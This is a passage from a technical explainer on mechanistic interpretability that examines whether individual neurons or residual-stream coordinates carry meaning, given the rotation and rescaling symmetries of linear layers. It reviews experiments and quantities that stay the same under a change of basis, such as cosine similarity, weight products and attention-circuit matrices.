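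The two experiments also used different training data and may have examined different layers, so the second is not a strict repetition of the first. The score is biased too, because it doesn't count meaningful properties that have no label in the collection. If random directions tended to represent such properties, the score would understate how interpretable they are. The 80 percent drop shows that the units of this layer match human labels much better than random directions do.

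### Removing a ReLU

If ReLU is why concepts line up with units, rotation should not reduce interpretability in a layer without it. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, a network whose blocks add their outputs to a running vector, much as a transformer's do, but which also applies ReLU to the vector after each addition. They trained a modified version without that ReLU and also tested a ConvNeXt, a newer network that has no activation function at that point. All three networks were trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

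| Network | ReLU on the running vector | Units that match a concept, as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Yes | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | More |

This is the most direct evidence that the nonlinearity gives single units their advantage. The standard and modified ResNets have the same structure, except that the modified one lacks the ReLU, and only the standard one lost interpretable units when rotated. The modified network still classified well, with 76.1 percent accuracy over 1,000 classes. However, the researchers downloaded the weights of the standard network and trained the modified one themselves, so the training procedures may also have differed.

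The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept, in any basis. A flat line therefore means that the modified network's units were about as hard to interpret as its random directions, not that its rotated directions were as interpretable as the standard ResNet's units. Starting with few matches also leaves less room for the number to fall.

The standard network must have more matching units because it learned different weights with ReLU in place. ReLU's effect on the measurement can't explain the difference, since replacing a unit's negative values with zero doesn't change which regions are in its top 0.5 percent, as long as the unit is active in at least that many places.

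The increase in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, because the symmetry of a linear layer predicts no change. Godfrey and colleagues were surprised to see a similar increase when they rotated layers inside the residual blocks of the ResNets. One possible cause, which they did not test, is a single strong feature. Suppose one of 256 units responds to the sky with a strength of 100 and the rest contain only noise of size 1. A random rotation gives every new unit a share of the sky signal, typically of size 100/√256 = 6.25. About half of these shares are positive, so roughly a hundred units would now detect the sky instead of one. This would raise the proportion of units that match a concept, which Godfrey and colleagues plotted, but the number of distinct concepts, which Bau and colleagues counted, would still be one.

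### An activation function without axes

Removing an activation function also removes some of the network's ability to compute nonlinear functions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, kept the nonlinearity and removed only its dependence on the axes. The usual tanh function squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1 separately. Bird compared it with a version that squeezes the length of the whole vector and keeps its direction:

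σ(z) = tanh(‖z‖) z/‖z‖,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. For a vector along an axis, the two versions agree. For instance, both turn (2, 0) into (0.96, 0). For (1, 1), the usual version gives (0.76, 0.76) and the other gives (0.63, 0.63).

The second version passes the earlier test for harmless changes of basis with any rotation Q. Since ‖Qz‖ = ‖z‖,

σ(Qz) = tanh(‖z‖) Qz/‖z‖ = Qσ(z).

A layer can therefore be nonlinear and still have arbitrary axes.

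Bird trained autoencoders with each version of tanh and chose the other components so that they favoured no direction. With the usual tanh, the activation vectors tended to gather into discrete clusters arranged around the axes, even though the data varied almost continuously. With the rotation-friendly version, they tended to remain continuous. Comparing variants of leaky ReLU showed a similar tendency.

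Clusters around the axes could make single units easier to interpret, because each unit would tend to be clearly on or off. But Bird regards the clusters as an artefact of the activation function, and found preliminary signs that they occur with larger reconstruction errors. If the clusters are an artefact, a unit may seem to detect a distinct category partly because of the shape of tanh, even though the property it responds to varies smoothly in the data. Bird studied how activation vectors are arranged in small autoencoders, and did not measure how well people can interpret the units.

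### Directions that beat single units

Other directions may be easier to interpret than single units, even if units are easier to interpret than random directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used K-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, and took the direction of each cluster's centre.

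Klindt and colleagues scored each direction by the average similarity between the five images that activated it most, as measured by a separate image network. To check that this network could reasonably stand in for people, they used data from an earlier experiment in which participants saw example images for a unit and then chose which of two new images would also activate it. The network's choices agreed moderately well with the participants' choices for early layers, so they concentrated on one of those layers.

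The K-means directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units, whether K-means produced 128, 256 or 512 directions. They also scored higher than directions from several other algorithms. In a version of the choice test without human participants, it was easier to predict which images would activate the K-means directions than which would activate the units, and the difference was largest for similarity in colour.

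Klindt and colleagues then added the values of two units at a time, after putting them on the same scale. Most sums were less interpretable than the better of the two units, as we would expect if units have an advantage over arbitrary mixtures. But a good fraction of the sums were more interpretable. Adding another unit helped least when a unit was already easy to interpret.

These results have the same weakness as the 2013 experiment because they depend on the similarity of top images. K-means groups inputs with similar activation vectors, so if the network places similar images close together, the top images along a cluster's direction will tend to look alike. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between units and clusters even in networks with random weights, so part of the advantage must come from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

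The same pattern appeared in recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, where K-means directions were again easier to interpret than single recording sites. Combinations of cells can be easier to interpret than the cells themselves, even though we can't rotate a brain's cells as we can rotate a linear layer.

### Do different training runs find the same units?

If training led to one natural set of units, two runs on the same data should find the same units, though perhaps in a different order. As we saw earlier, the units of separately trained networks match poorly. Brown and colleagues also checked whether units match better in wider networks, since the random starting weights should make no difference with infinitely many units per layer.

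Researchers had previously matched the units of two networks and averaged their weights. In wide networks, the averaged network performed almost as well as the originals on CIFAR-10, which could mean that both originals had learned nearly the same units. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks up to 32 times as wide as the narrowest. Averaging worked better in wide networks, but the correlation between matched units hardly changed with width.

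They found that averaging two networks' weights works better as width increases, even without matching the units first. Averaging a network with one that has only random weights also does less damage when the networks are wide. Wide networks therefore seem to tolerate any disturbance of their weights better, which can make two networks look more alike than they are.

Comparing rotations with reorderings shows how much of the mismatch between two networks comes from the choice of axes. Godfrey and colleagues did this for 32 pairs of small image classifiers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best reordering and rescaling of units gave an average of 0.62 in one early layer and 0.44 in a later one. (Units with no correlation would score about 0.29.) Allowing any rotation raised the averages to 0.77 and 0.51. A more flexible transformation should fit better, but even the best rotation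 left the later layers far from identical, so the two networks hadn't simply learned the same activation vectors in different coordinates.

Brown and colleagues made matched units in two networks correlate much more strongly by giving both networks the same early layers. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. In ConvNeXt models and vision transformers, two shared blocks were enough to increase this correlation significantly. In both architectures, later blocks read from and add to a running vector that the early blocks have already written to, which may lead them to keep using the same axes.

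Poor matching between runs is consistent with the results of Bau and colleagues, because each run could produce many units that match a concept, with different concepts or different mixtures in each. But it means researchers can't apply a list of labelled units from one network to another, even if the two differ only in their random starting weights.

### The signs of residual-stream coordinates

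The experiments so far concern image networks. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) makes a much stronger claim about transformers, that the individual coordinates of the residual stream already form a usable set of features. It proposes that a coordinate's sign encodes content and its size encodes confidence.

The method starts with a category, such as animals, and 50 example tokens. Nalagatla runs every token in the model's vocabulary through the model on its own and records the sign of each coordinate at one layer. If p is the share of examples for which a coordinate is positive, and q is the share in the rest of the vocabulary, the coordinate's score is

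(1 + |p − q|)/2.

A score of 0.5 means the sign is equally common in both groups. Coordinates that score above a threshold, usually 0.75, form the category's pattern. At a threshold of 0.75, the sign's frequency must differ between the groups by at least 50 percentage points. To classify a new token, we count how many of its signs match the pattern.

Nalagatla tested 175 categories in four language models. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 0.993, where AUC is the probability that a random member of the category gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The best single coordinate for each category averaged between 0.77 and 0.84. Training improved these single-coordinate averages, which were between 0.60 and 0.68 in models with random weights.

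Nalagatla also used shuffled weights, scrambled signs and random sets of example tokens as controls, but did not apply the method in a randomly rotated basis. Without that control, we can't tell whether the signs work because the standard axes are special or because signs would work along any axes.

There is a good reason to suspect the latter. Take two activation vectors at an angle θ to each other, and project both onto a random direction. The two projections have opposite signs only if the boundary perpendicular to that direction passes between the vectors. In the plane that contains both vectors, every orientation of this boundary is equally likely, so

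probability of equal signs = 1 − θ/180°.

The components of two perpendicular vectors have the same sign along half of all random directions, and those of two vectors 60 degrees apart have the same sign along two thirds. With 2,560 coordinates, as in one of Nalagatla's models, the share of matching signs would usually be within about two percentage points of the expected share for the angle between the vectors. So if animal tokens have activation vectors that point in similar directions, their signs will agree unusually often in any randomly rotated basis.

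Other results in the paper don't distinguish between these explanations either. A trained logistic regression did only slightly better than counting signs, and Nalagatla takes this to mean that a learned rotation adds almost nothing. But logistic regression projects the activation vector onto one learned direction, which is available in every rotated basis, so rotating the activations wouldn't change its accuracy, provided that any penalty on the weights treats all directions alike.

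A sign pattern isn't close to the axis of any unit, either. In one comparison, each pattern had about 200 coordinates. If we ignore the sizes of the coordinates and weight them equally, matching a pattern is similar to projecting onto a direction with 200 entries of ±1/√200. That direction is about 86 degrees from the axis of each of those 200 coordinates and perpendicular to every other axis.

The method also worked about equally well in parts of the transformer where the architecture treats axes very differently. The average AUC for MLP neurons, whose axes are fixed, was within 0.02 of the average for the residual stream. When Nalagatla used the keys or values of attention heads, all 175 categories did better than random sets of example tokens, even though we can mix the coordinates of a head's values with any invertible map. We would expect these results if reading signs works in almost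 any basis, though training may have made the axes special in all these places.

The missing test would be easy to run, because it only requires multiplying the stored activation vectors by a random rotation and repeating the analysis. But outlier coordinates would make the result harder to interpret. Suppose one of 2,560 coordinates is 200 for every token and the others vary with a standard deviation of 1. In the standard basis, the outlier makes only its own sign uninformative. A random rotation adds a constant of typical size 200/√2560, or about 4, to every coordinate, so most signs would be the same for nearly every token. The method would then fail even if the other 2,559 coordinates were no more meaningful than random directions.

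A fair test would therefore subtract each coordinate's average before taking signs, in both bases. Nalagatla already does this when searching for features without labelled examples. If the standard basis still did better, that would be evidence that its axes carry meaning. If the difference disappeared, its only advantage would be that it keeps the outliers from affecting the other coordinates.

Nalagatla also reversed the signs in a category's pattern while the model was running. In most cases tested, this lowered the scores of the category's words by 5 to 24 logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). Reversing the same number of random coordinates had much less effect, so the patterns have a causal role, at least near the output, where the intervention worked. But reversing fewer than about 200 to 500 coordinates had no effect, so even if the general claim is correct,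 the meaning belongs to large groups of coordinates and not to single units.

### Neurons and learned directions in language models

Recent comparisons in language models mostly compare units with learned directions rather than random ones. The learned directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions so that a few of them are enough to describe each activation vector.

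Nalagatla compared sign patterns with a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3-4B. The patterns had an average AUC of 0.952, and the autoencoder's best single direction had 0.824. A trained classifier that combined 20 of the autoencoder's directions reached 0.958. Each pattern used about 200 coordinates, chosen using labelled examples, and was compared with one or 20 learned directions. The results therefore don't show whether a single coordinate is easier to interpret than a single learned direction.

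In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a better case for individual units, but their results concern MLP neurons. They report that these neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder directions, in the sense that a small number of either can account for what a model does on a task. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represented individual steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's output by manipulating them.

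An elementwise operation fixes the axes of these neurons, so the result is consistent with the pattern in the image networks and doesn't support interpreting single coordinates of the residual stream. A circuit can also be sparse without its neurons having simple labels, because each of its few neurons may do several unrelated things.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) address neurons of this kind. They project a neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary, which gives one number per token. They find that neurons with a single coherent concept have high kurtosis across these numbers, meaning that a few tokens stand out strongly. Their method learns rotations of the neuron's weights that maximize this kurtosis, which splits the neuron into several directions.

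This use of kurtosis avoids the earlier problem with outlier coordinates. Here we take the kurtosis of the inner products between a neuron's weights and the token vectors, and these products stay the same if we rotate the residual stream and adjust all the weights to match. High kurtosis therefore can't come from the choice of axes in the stream.

In two language models, ablating one of the learned directions selectively removed the neuron's response to certain inputs or its promotion of a specific concept. Neuron descriptions made by combining descriptions of the separate directions also beat those based on activating inputs by a factor of two to three in direct comparisons. So even where the architecture fixes the axes, a single neuron can contain several parts that are easier to describe than the whole.

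## What can be said about a linear layer without choosing axes?

A change of basis can alter every unit's label and every ablation result in a linear layer, but some facts about the layer stay the same. A statement about the layer's role in the computation should stay true under every change of basis that the network permits. A statement that fails this test may be true of one set of weights but is false of others that compute the same function.

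A plain linear layer and the values of an attention head allow any invertible change of axes, but the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm allows only rotations.

### Three groups of quantities

| Stays the same under | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Any invertible map | The product W_2W_1 and its singular vectors; the rank of the activations; what a linear readout can decode; a readout vector applied to an activation vector |
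| Rotations only | Lengths and angles; cosine similarity; the similarity matrix; the variance along a direction |
| Neither | A single unit's activation; the number of zeros in a hidden vector; the effect of removing a unit |

When a statement mentions a direction, we move that direction along with the activations before checking the statement again. We can't do this for "unit 1", which always means the first axis of the current basis, so statements about units go in the last row.

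The dog-and-snow network has W_1 = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged, and W_2 = (1, 1). A picture of a dog without snow has input (1, 0), and a picture of a dog in snow has input (1, 1). Their hidden vectors are (2, 0) and (2, 1). Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For these two hidden vectors, it is 4/(2 × 2.24) = 0.89.

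If we stretch the second hidden axis tenfold and divide the second output weight by ten, the hidden vectors become (2, 0) and (2, 10). Their cosine falls to 0.20, but the outputs are still 2 and 3.

| | Original | Rotated by 45° | Second axis stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector, dog | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (2, 0) |
| Hidden vector, dog in snow | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | (2, 10) |
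| Outputs | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Cosine of the two hidden vectors | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Distance between them | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Zeros in the hidden vector for "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output for "dog in snow" without unit 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The stretch doesn't affect the last two rows because it keeps each unit on its own axis. A shear would change them, as it did in the earlier ablation example.

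If the layer has biases, cosines are even less stable. Adding 5 to the first unit's bias and correcting for it later changes the original hidden vectors to (7, 0) and (7, 1). Their cosine becomes 0.99, while the distance between them is still 1.

The singular vectors of W_2W_1 rank the input directions by how strongly they affect the output. Here the product is (2, 1), so only one input direction matters, (0.89, 0.45), and a change along (−1, 2) has no effect. This holds in every version of the network, as long as the inputs and outputs have fixed coordinates, such as pixels or words. The singular vectors of W_1 alone are less informative because they can differ between versions. W_1 amplifies "dog" most in the original network and "snow" most in the stretched one, where W_1 is diag(2, 10).

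The rank of the hidden activations passes the test, as the product W_2W_1 does, and it describes the hidden layer itself. Rank is the number of dimensions the activations span. It is two in this network because the layer represents dogs and snow separately, even though the output uses only their weighted sum. A different network could compute the same function with a single hidden unit and a rank of one. No change of basis turns one network into the other, so their hidden layers differ in more than the choice of axes.

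An invertible map also preserves what a linear readout can decode. If some readout vector recovers snow from the original activations, another recovers it from the mapped ones. However, researchers usually train readouts with a penalty on large weights, and that penalty depends on the basis. Reading off snow takes a weight of 1 in the original network and 0.1 in the stretched one, so the squared penalty is 100 times smaller in the stretched network. A penalised readout could find snow more easily there, although both networks contain the same information.

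### Reading and writing directions

A vector can play two roles in a linear layer. Adding snow to a picture adds the second column of W_1, (0, 1), to the activation vector, so we can call that column a writing direction. The output is the inner product of the activation vector with the row of W_2, (1, 1), so that row is a reading direction.

As we saw with word vectors, writing and reading directions must change in different ways. An invertible map M changes a writing direction a to Ma and a reading direction r to (M⁻¹)ᵀr, so only their inner product, ⟨r, a⟩, stays fixed.

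In the stretched network, the writing direction for snow is (0, 10) and the reading direction is (1, 0.1). Their inner product is 1, as before, so snow still raises the output by 1. For a rotation Q, (Q⁻¹)ᵀ equals Q, so writing and reading directions change in the same way and the distinction between them is easy to overlook.

The distinction between reading and writing directions matters when researchers use one as if it were the other. Suppose we try to raise the output by adding its reading direction to the activations. In the original network, this means adding (1, 1), which raises the output by 2, but in the stretched network it means adding (1, 0.1), which raises the output by only 1.01. To repeat the original intervention in the stretched network, we would have to treat (1, 1) as a writing direction and add (1, 10).

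The gradient of an output with respect to the activations is a reading direction, and so are the weights of a trained linear classifier. The difference between two activation vectors is a writing direction. In a layer that permits any invertible map, the cosine between a classifier's weights and such a difference depends on which map is chosen.

Ablation uses the same vector in both roles. In h − ⟨h, v⟩v, the inner product reads how far h lies along v, and the subtraction then removes that much of v. To carry the operation through a general invertible map, we need two vectors:

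h − ⟨r, h⟩a, where ⟨r, a⟩ = 1.

In the sheared network from earlier, the hidden vector for a dog in snow is (100, 1) and the output weights are (1, −97). Removing unit 1 lowered the output from 3 to −97. To repeat the ablation of unit 1 from the original network, we instead take a = (1, 0) and r = (1, −98). The inner product ⟨r, h⟩ is 2, so the hidden vector becomes (98, 1) and the output is 1, as in the original network. An ablation result can therefore hold in every version of a network, but only if we specify both what we read and what we subtract.

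### Cosine similarity in recommendation models

People often use cosine similarity to decide whether two words, products or users are alike. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the answer can be arbitrary, even in simple linear models. In the recommendation models it studies, each item has two vectors, a and b. A user's vector is the sum of the a vectors of the items in their history, and the score for a new item is the inner product of the user's vector with the item's b.

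This is a two-layer linear network, with a as a writing direction and b as a reading direction. Suppose there are only two items, and having consumed one of them adds 0.5 to its own score and 0.3 to the other's. All three versions below do this:

| Vectors a | Vectors b | Cosine between the two b vectors |
|---|---|---|
| (0.57, 0.14) and (0.57, −0.14) | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| (0.63, 0.32) and (0.63, −0.32) | (0.63, 0.32) and (0.63, −0.32) | 0.60 |
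| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | (0.57, 0.14) and (0.57, −0.14) | 0.88 |

The two items are unrelated in the first version and very similar in the last, yet both versions give every user the same recommendations. Steck and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of items. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

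Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the penalty. Let A and B be the matrices whose rows are the a and b vectors, and let X be the table of which users consumed which items. A penalty on the product ABᵀ doesn't constrain the cosines, because every version has the same product. A penalty on the squared entries of XA (the user vectors) plus those of B fixes the cosines, leaving only rotations free.

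The second penalty gives unique cosines, but it isn't always the better choice, because earlier experiments had found that the first gave more accurate predictions on new data. A unique cosine also isn't necessarily a good measure of similarity, and Steck and colleagues left open whether the unique values are the best ones to use. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, they compared three reasonable scalings under the first penalty with the unique solution under the second, and found that the patterns of item similarity differed greatly.

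One of their remedies is to compare the lists of scores that the model gives two users over all items, instead of comparing the users' hidden vectors. Those scores depend only on the product of the matrices, so the comparison gives the same result in every version.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective. It argues that if training forces every item vector to have length one, the arbitrary scaling never arises, because stretching an axis would break this constraint. Normalising after training doesn't help, because training has already fixed one scaling.

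However, his proof that the constraint removes all rescaling overlooks a case. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length one and are perpendicular. Stretching the first axis and shrinking the second can turn them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length one but are only 60 degrees apart. Ruling this out for general invertible maps takes at least k(k + 1)/2 items in different positions, where k is the number of coordinates. The simulation by Steck and colleagues had 50 coordinates, so it would have needed at least 1,275 items, but it used 1,000. Requiring the user vectors to have length one as well would add constraints.

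Bouhsine is still right about the broader point that a similarity measure is only as good as its match with the training objective. The measure can be arbitrary if training permits changes that alter its value.

### What weight decay fixes

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it doesn't favour any rotation but can favour one stretch over another. In the dog-and-snow network, this sum is 7 in the original version and about 105 after the tenfold stretch.

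The output needs only one hidden direction, so we can find the version with the smallest sum of squared weights using a single unit with incoming weights c(2, 1) and output weight 1/c. The sum, 5c² + 1/c², is smallest when its two terms are equal, at about 4.47. This gives incoming weights of (1.34, 0.67) and an output weight of 1.50. The hidden vectors for the two pictures now point in the same direction, with lengths 1.34 and 2.01, so their cosine is 1.

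Layers that compute the same function can therefore have cosines of 0.89, 0.20 or 1, and weight decay favours 1. At that value, the layer distinguishes dogs from snow only by their effect on the output.

### Equally good networks with different geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described all the weights that minimize a two-layer linear network's squared error on the training data. They assumed that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output. Invertible maps don't generate all of these solutions from a single one, because they preserve rank and a hidden layer can carry extra information that doesn't affect the output.

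The solutions with the lowest training error can have almost any hidden geometry. Braun and colleagues trained a network on 16 items, each with a random input vector. The targets gave each item's place in a hierarchy. A pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. They then found a solution whose table of activations, with a row for each of the 16 hidden units and a column for each item, forms a picture of an elephant. This solution's similarity matrix has a clear structure that comes from the elephant and is unrelated to the hierarchy.

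This is possible because the first matrix can send 16 independent input vectors to any 16 points. As long as those points are also independent, the second matrix can map them to the right outputs. The hidden layer has to preserve the information the task needs, but it can arrange that information in almost any way.

Minimising the sum of squared weights restricts it much more. Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the simplest linear map that fits the data, where S contains the singular values and the columns of U and V are the output and input directions they belong to. Braun and colleagues proved that every solution with the smallest sum has the form

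W_1 = R√S Vᵀ and W_2 = U√S Rᵀ,

where R can be any matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. Since RᵀR is the identity, R cancels from every inner product between activation vectors, and the similarity matrix is

(W_1X)ᵀ(W_1X) = XᵀVSVᵀX,

where the columns of X are now the inputs. The data determine everything on the right-hand side. In the hierarchy task, this matrix combined the similarity of the random input vectors with that of the items' places in the hierarchy. The individual activations still looked unstructured, because R was random.

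Braun and colleagues' second criterion adds the squared activations over the dataset to the squared output weights. Like the first, it fixes the similarity matrix but leaves R free, and in the hierarchy task the result followed the hierarchy. Steck and colleagues' second penalty contains the same quantity, since XA is the table of hidden user vectors. The second criterion agrees with the first if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but otherwise the two can produce different similarity matrices for the same function.

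### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Many geometries work equally well. Braun and colleagues found that choosing a good one can make the network more robust, depending on where the noise is.

Networks that compute the same function respond identically to any change in the input, so they are equally robust to input noise and equally accurate on new data. These properties can give a reason to prefer one overall map over another, but not to prefer a particular hidden geometry for the same map.

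Noise in the weights is different. Suppose we add independent noise with variance σ² to every weight, and feed in the picture of a dog in snow. Noise in W_2 gets multiplied by the hidden vector, so it does more damage when that vector is long. Noise in W_1 gets multiplied by the output weights. If σ is small, the two contributions to the output's variance are approximately:

| Version | From noise in W_2 | From noise in W_1 | Total |
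|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5σ² | 4σ² | 9σ² |
| Rotated by 45° | 5σ² | 4σ² | 9σ² |
| Second axis stretched tenfold | 104σ² | 2σ² | 106σ² |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 4σ² | 4.5σ² | 8.5σ² |

Stretching makes the network far more sensitive to weight noise, although it still computes the same function. Braun and colleagues proved that, with suitably scaled noise in each layer, the networks most robust to weight noise are exactly those that satisfy their second criterion. Robustness to weight noise therefore determines the similarity matrix but doesn't favour any rotation, so even a strong pressure towards robust weights would not explain why a single unit should have a meaning.

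These results concern which solutions exist and how they respond to noise, not which solution a particular training run will find. Braun and colleagues note that their results fit with other work in which gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, but we would need to check that a given network has found such a solution before relying on its similarity matrix.

They also tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Preserving the predicted digits is a weaker requirement than preserving the exact outputs, but the result still shows that the problem isn't limited to linear layers. Theiss and colleagues later confirmed this for changes that preserve the function exactly.

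### Comparing two networks

Researchers often compare a network with another network, or with a brain, by using linear regression to predict one set of activations from the other. They take a good prediction as a sign that the two systems process information in similar ways. Braun and colleagues tested this by taking random walks through the solutions of linear networks, changing the weights step by step while keeping each network's outputs on the training data fixed.

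How well the regression worked depended mostly on the type of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Solutions with nearly arbitrary geometry carried information that the task didn't need. Their activations predicted those of other networks well, but were hard to predict from low-norm solutions, which had discarded that information. A high score may therefore simply mean that the hidden layer of the network used to make the prediction contains more information.

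In another test, Braun and colleagues trained a linear readout on the activations at the start of a walk and kept using it as the network's weights changed. The readout's error rose quickly, although the network's outputs stayed the same. The information was still in the activations, but reading it required a new readout. Neuroscientists have seen activity in animals' brains drift over time while behaviour remains stable, and Braun and colleagues suggest that such drift need not reflect any change in function.

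### Products of matrices in transformers

In a transformer, we can avoid many arbitrary choices of axes by studying matrices only in the combinations that the model uses. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, takes this approach. Its simplest example is a model with no layers, which turns a token into a vector with an embedding matrix W_E and predicts the next token with a second matrix W_U. The product W_UW_E is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, and the entries are the same whatever basis the vectors use. A large entry for "Barack" and "Obama" means that "Barack" makes "Obama" more likely to come next.

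An attention head has two such products. If x and y are the residual-stream vectors of two tokens, the score that determines how much the first attends to the second is

⟨W_Qx, W_Ky⟩ = xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky,

so the query and key matrices matter only through W_QᵀW_K. Similarly, the head passes information along only through W_OW_V, the output matrix times the value matrix. Any invertible map of the queries and keys, or of the values, cancels in these products. With rotary position encoding, there is a separate product W_QᵀRW_K for each distance between tokens, and the smaller set of permitted changes cancels in all of them.

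The products are much larger than their factors. With 4,096 coordinates in the stream and 128 per head, W_QᵀW_K has nearly 17 million entries, while its two factors have about one million between them. Running a model with the products would be very inefficient, but they are useful for analysis. Singh points out that the same reasoning applies to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a product BA of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. The columns of B and the rows of A are arbitrary in the same way as queries and keys, so it makes more sense to study BA.

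The products for an attention head still depend on the basis of the residual stream, but the eigenvalues of W_OW_V do not, because the head reads from and writes to the same space. If W_OW_V sends a vector v to λv, then λ is an eigenvalue. The 2021 paper mentions heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues. If λ is −0.9 and the stream contains v, such a head adds −0.9v and leaves only 0.1v, so these heads may delete information.

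We can also extend the products until they begin and end with tokens. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, W_EᵀW_QᵀW_KW_E gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and W_UW_OW_VW_E gives the effect that attending to any token has on every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these matrices has about 2.5 billion entries, but no entry depends on the choice of hidden axes.

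These tables can explain specific mistakes. One head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The attention table links "keep" to the current word, "in" or "at", and the other table links "keep" to the next word, "mind" or "bay". Neither table links all three words, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Softmax gives the same attention weights if we add the same number to all the scores for one query. We can therefore compare scores within a row of the attention table, but the 2021 paper found no clearly right way to compare scores between rows. In deeper models, earlier layers change the vectors that a head receives, so a table made only from the embeddings is incomplete.

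### Feature directions in toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues used a similar product to study how small networks store features. Their model compresses a list of features x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx and then tries to recover the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The ReLU comes after the second matrix, so the hidden layer itself is linear. Because the same W does both the writing and the reading, the network permits only rotations, and for any rotation O,

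(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW.

Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted WᵀW instead of W. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so the entry in row i and column j of WᵀW is the inner product of the directions for features i and j. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of these directions. A diagonal value near 1 means the model represents the feature, and a value near 0 means it does not. The other entries measure how much the features interfere with one another.

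For example, a version with 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden units behaved like a purely linear model when the features were usually present. WᵀW then had ones on the diagonal for the five most important features and zeros everywhere else, so the model kept those five and dropped the rest. The entries of W show this less clearly, because any rotation of the five directions works equally well.

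When features were rarely present, models stored more features than they had hidden units. In one case, five features in a two-unit layer pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Rotating a regular pentagon whose corners are at distance one from the centre can change every entry of W, but it leaves WᵀW the same. Neighbouring features still have an inner product of 0.31, and other pairs −0.81.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much a feature shares its direction by projecting all the other features onto it and adding up the squares. The sum is 0 for a feature perpendicular to the rest and 1.5 for every feature in the regular pentagon. When the sum is 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself.

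They then added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which removed the freedom to rotate it. This let them plot W directly, and many of the hidden neurons represented a single feature each.

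## How can meaningful directions be found when no axis is special?

Elhage and colleagues could plot the direction of every feature in their toy models because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody knows in advance which features a trained language model represents, and no direction is special in the architecture of a linear layer. Any method for finding meaningful directions therefore has to add an assumption about what makes a direction meaningful.

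| Method | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| Linear probes and differences of class means | We know which inputs have the property |
| Principal component analysis | Important directions have high variance and are perpendicular |
| Independent component analysis | The strengths of different features are statistically independent |
| Sparse autoencoders | Only a few features are active in any one input |

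### Labels

Suppose we have pictures labeled by whether they contain a dog. The simplest way to find a dog direction is to average the activation vectors of each class and subtract one average from the other. A linear probe instead trains a weight vector r so that ⟨r, h⟩ predicts the label of a picture with activation vector h.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a dog adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, and the picture's brightness adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). Brightness averages out over many pictures, so the difference of class means is (1, 0). But the projection onto (1, 0) also rises with brightness, so it detects dogs poorly. A probe with weights (1, −1) works better, because brightness cancels and a dog still adds 1. As before, the difference of means is a writing direction and the probe's weights are a reading direction.

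Labels only help with properties that someone has thought of. A probe will also find a direction for "dog or snow" if we give it those labels, whether or not the network uses that combination as a feature.

### Variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In the earlier autoencoder example, where the measurements had variances of 9, 4 and 1, this gives three definite axes.

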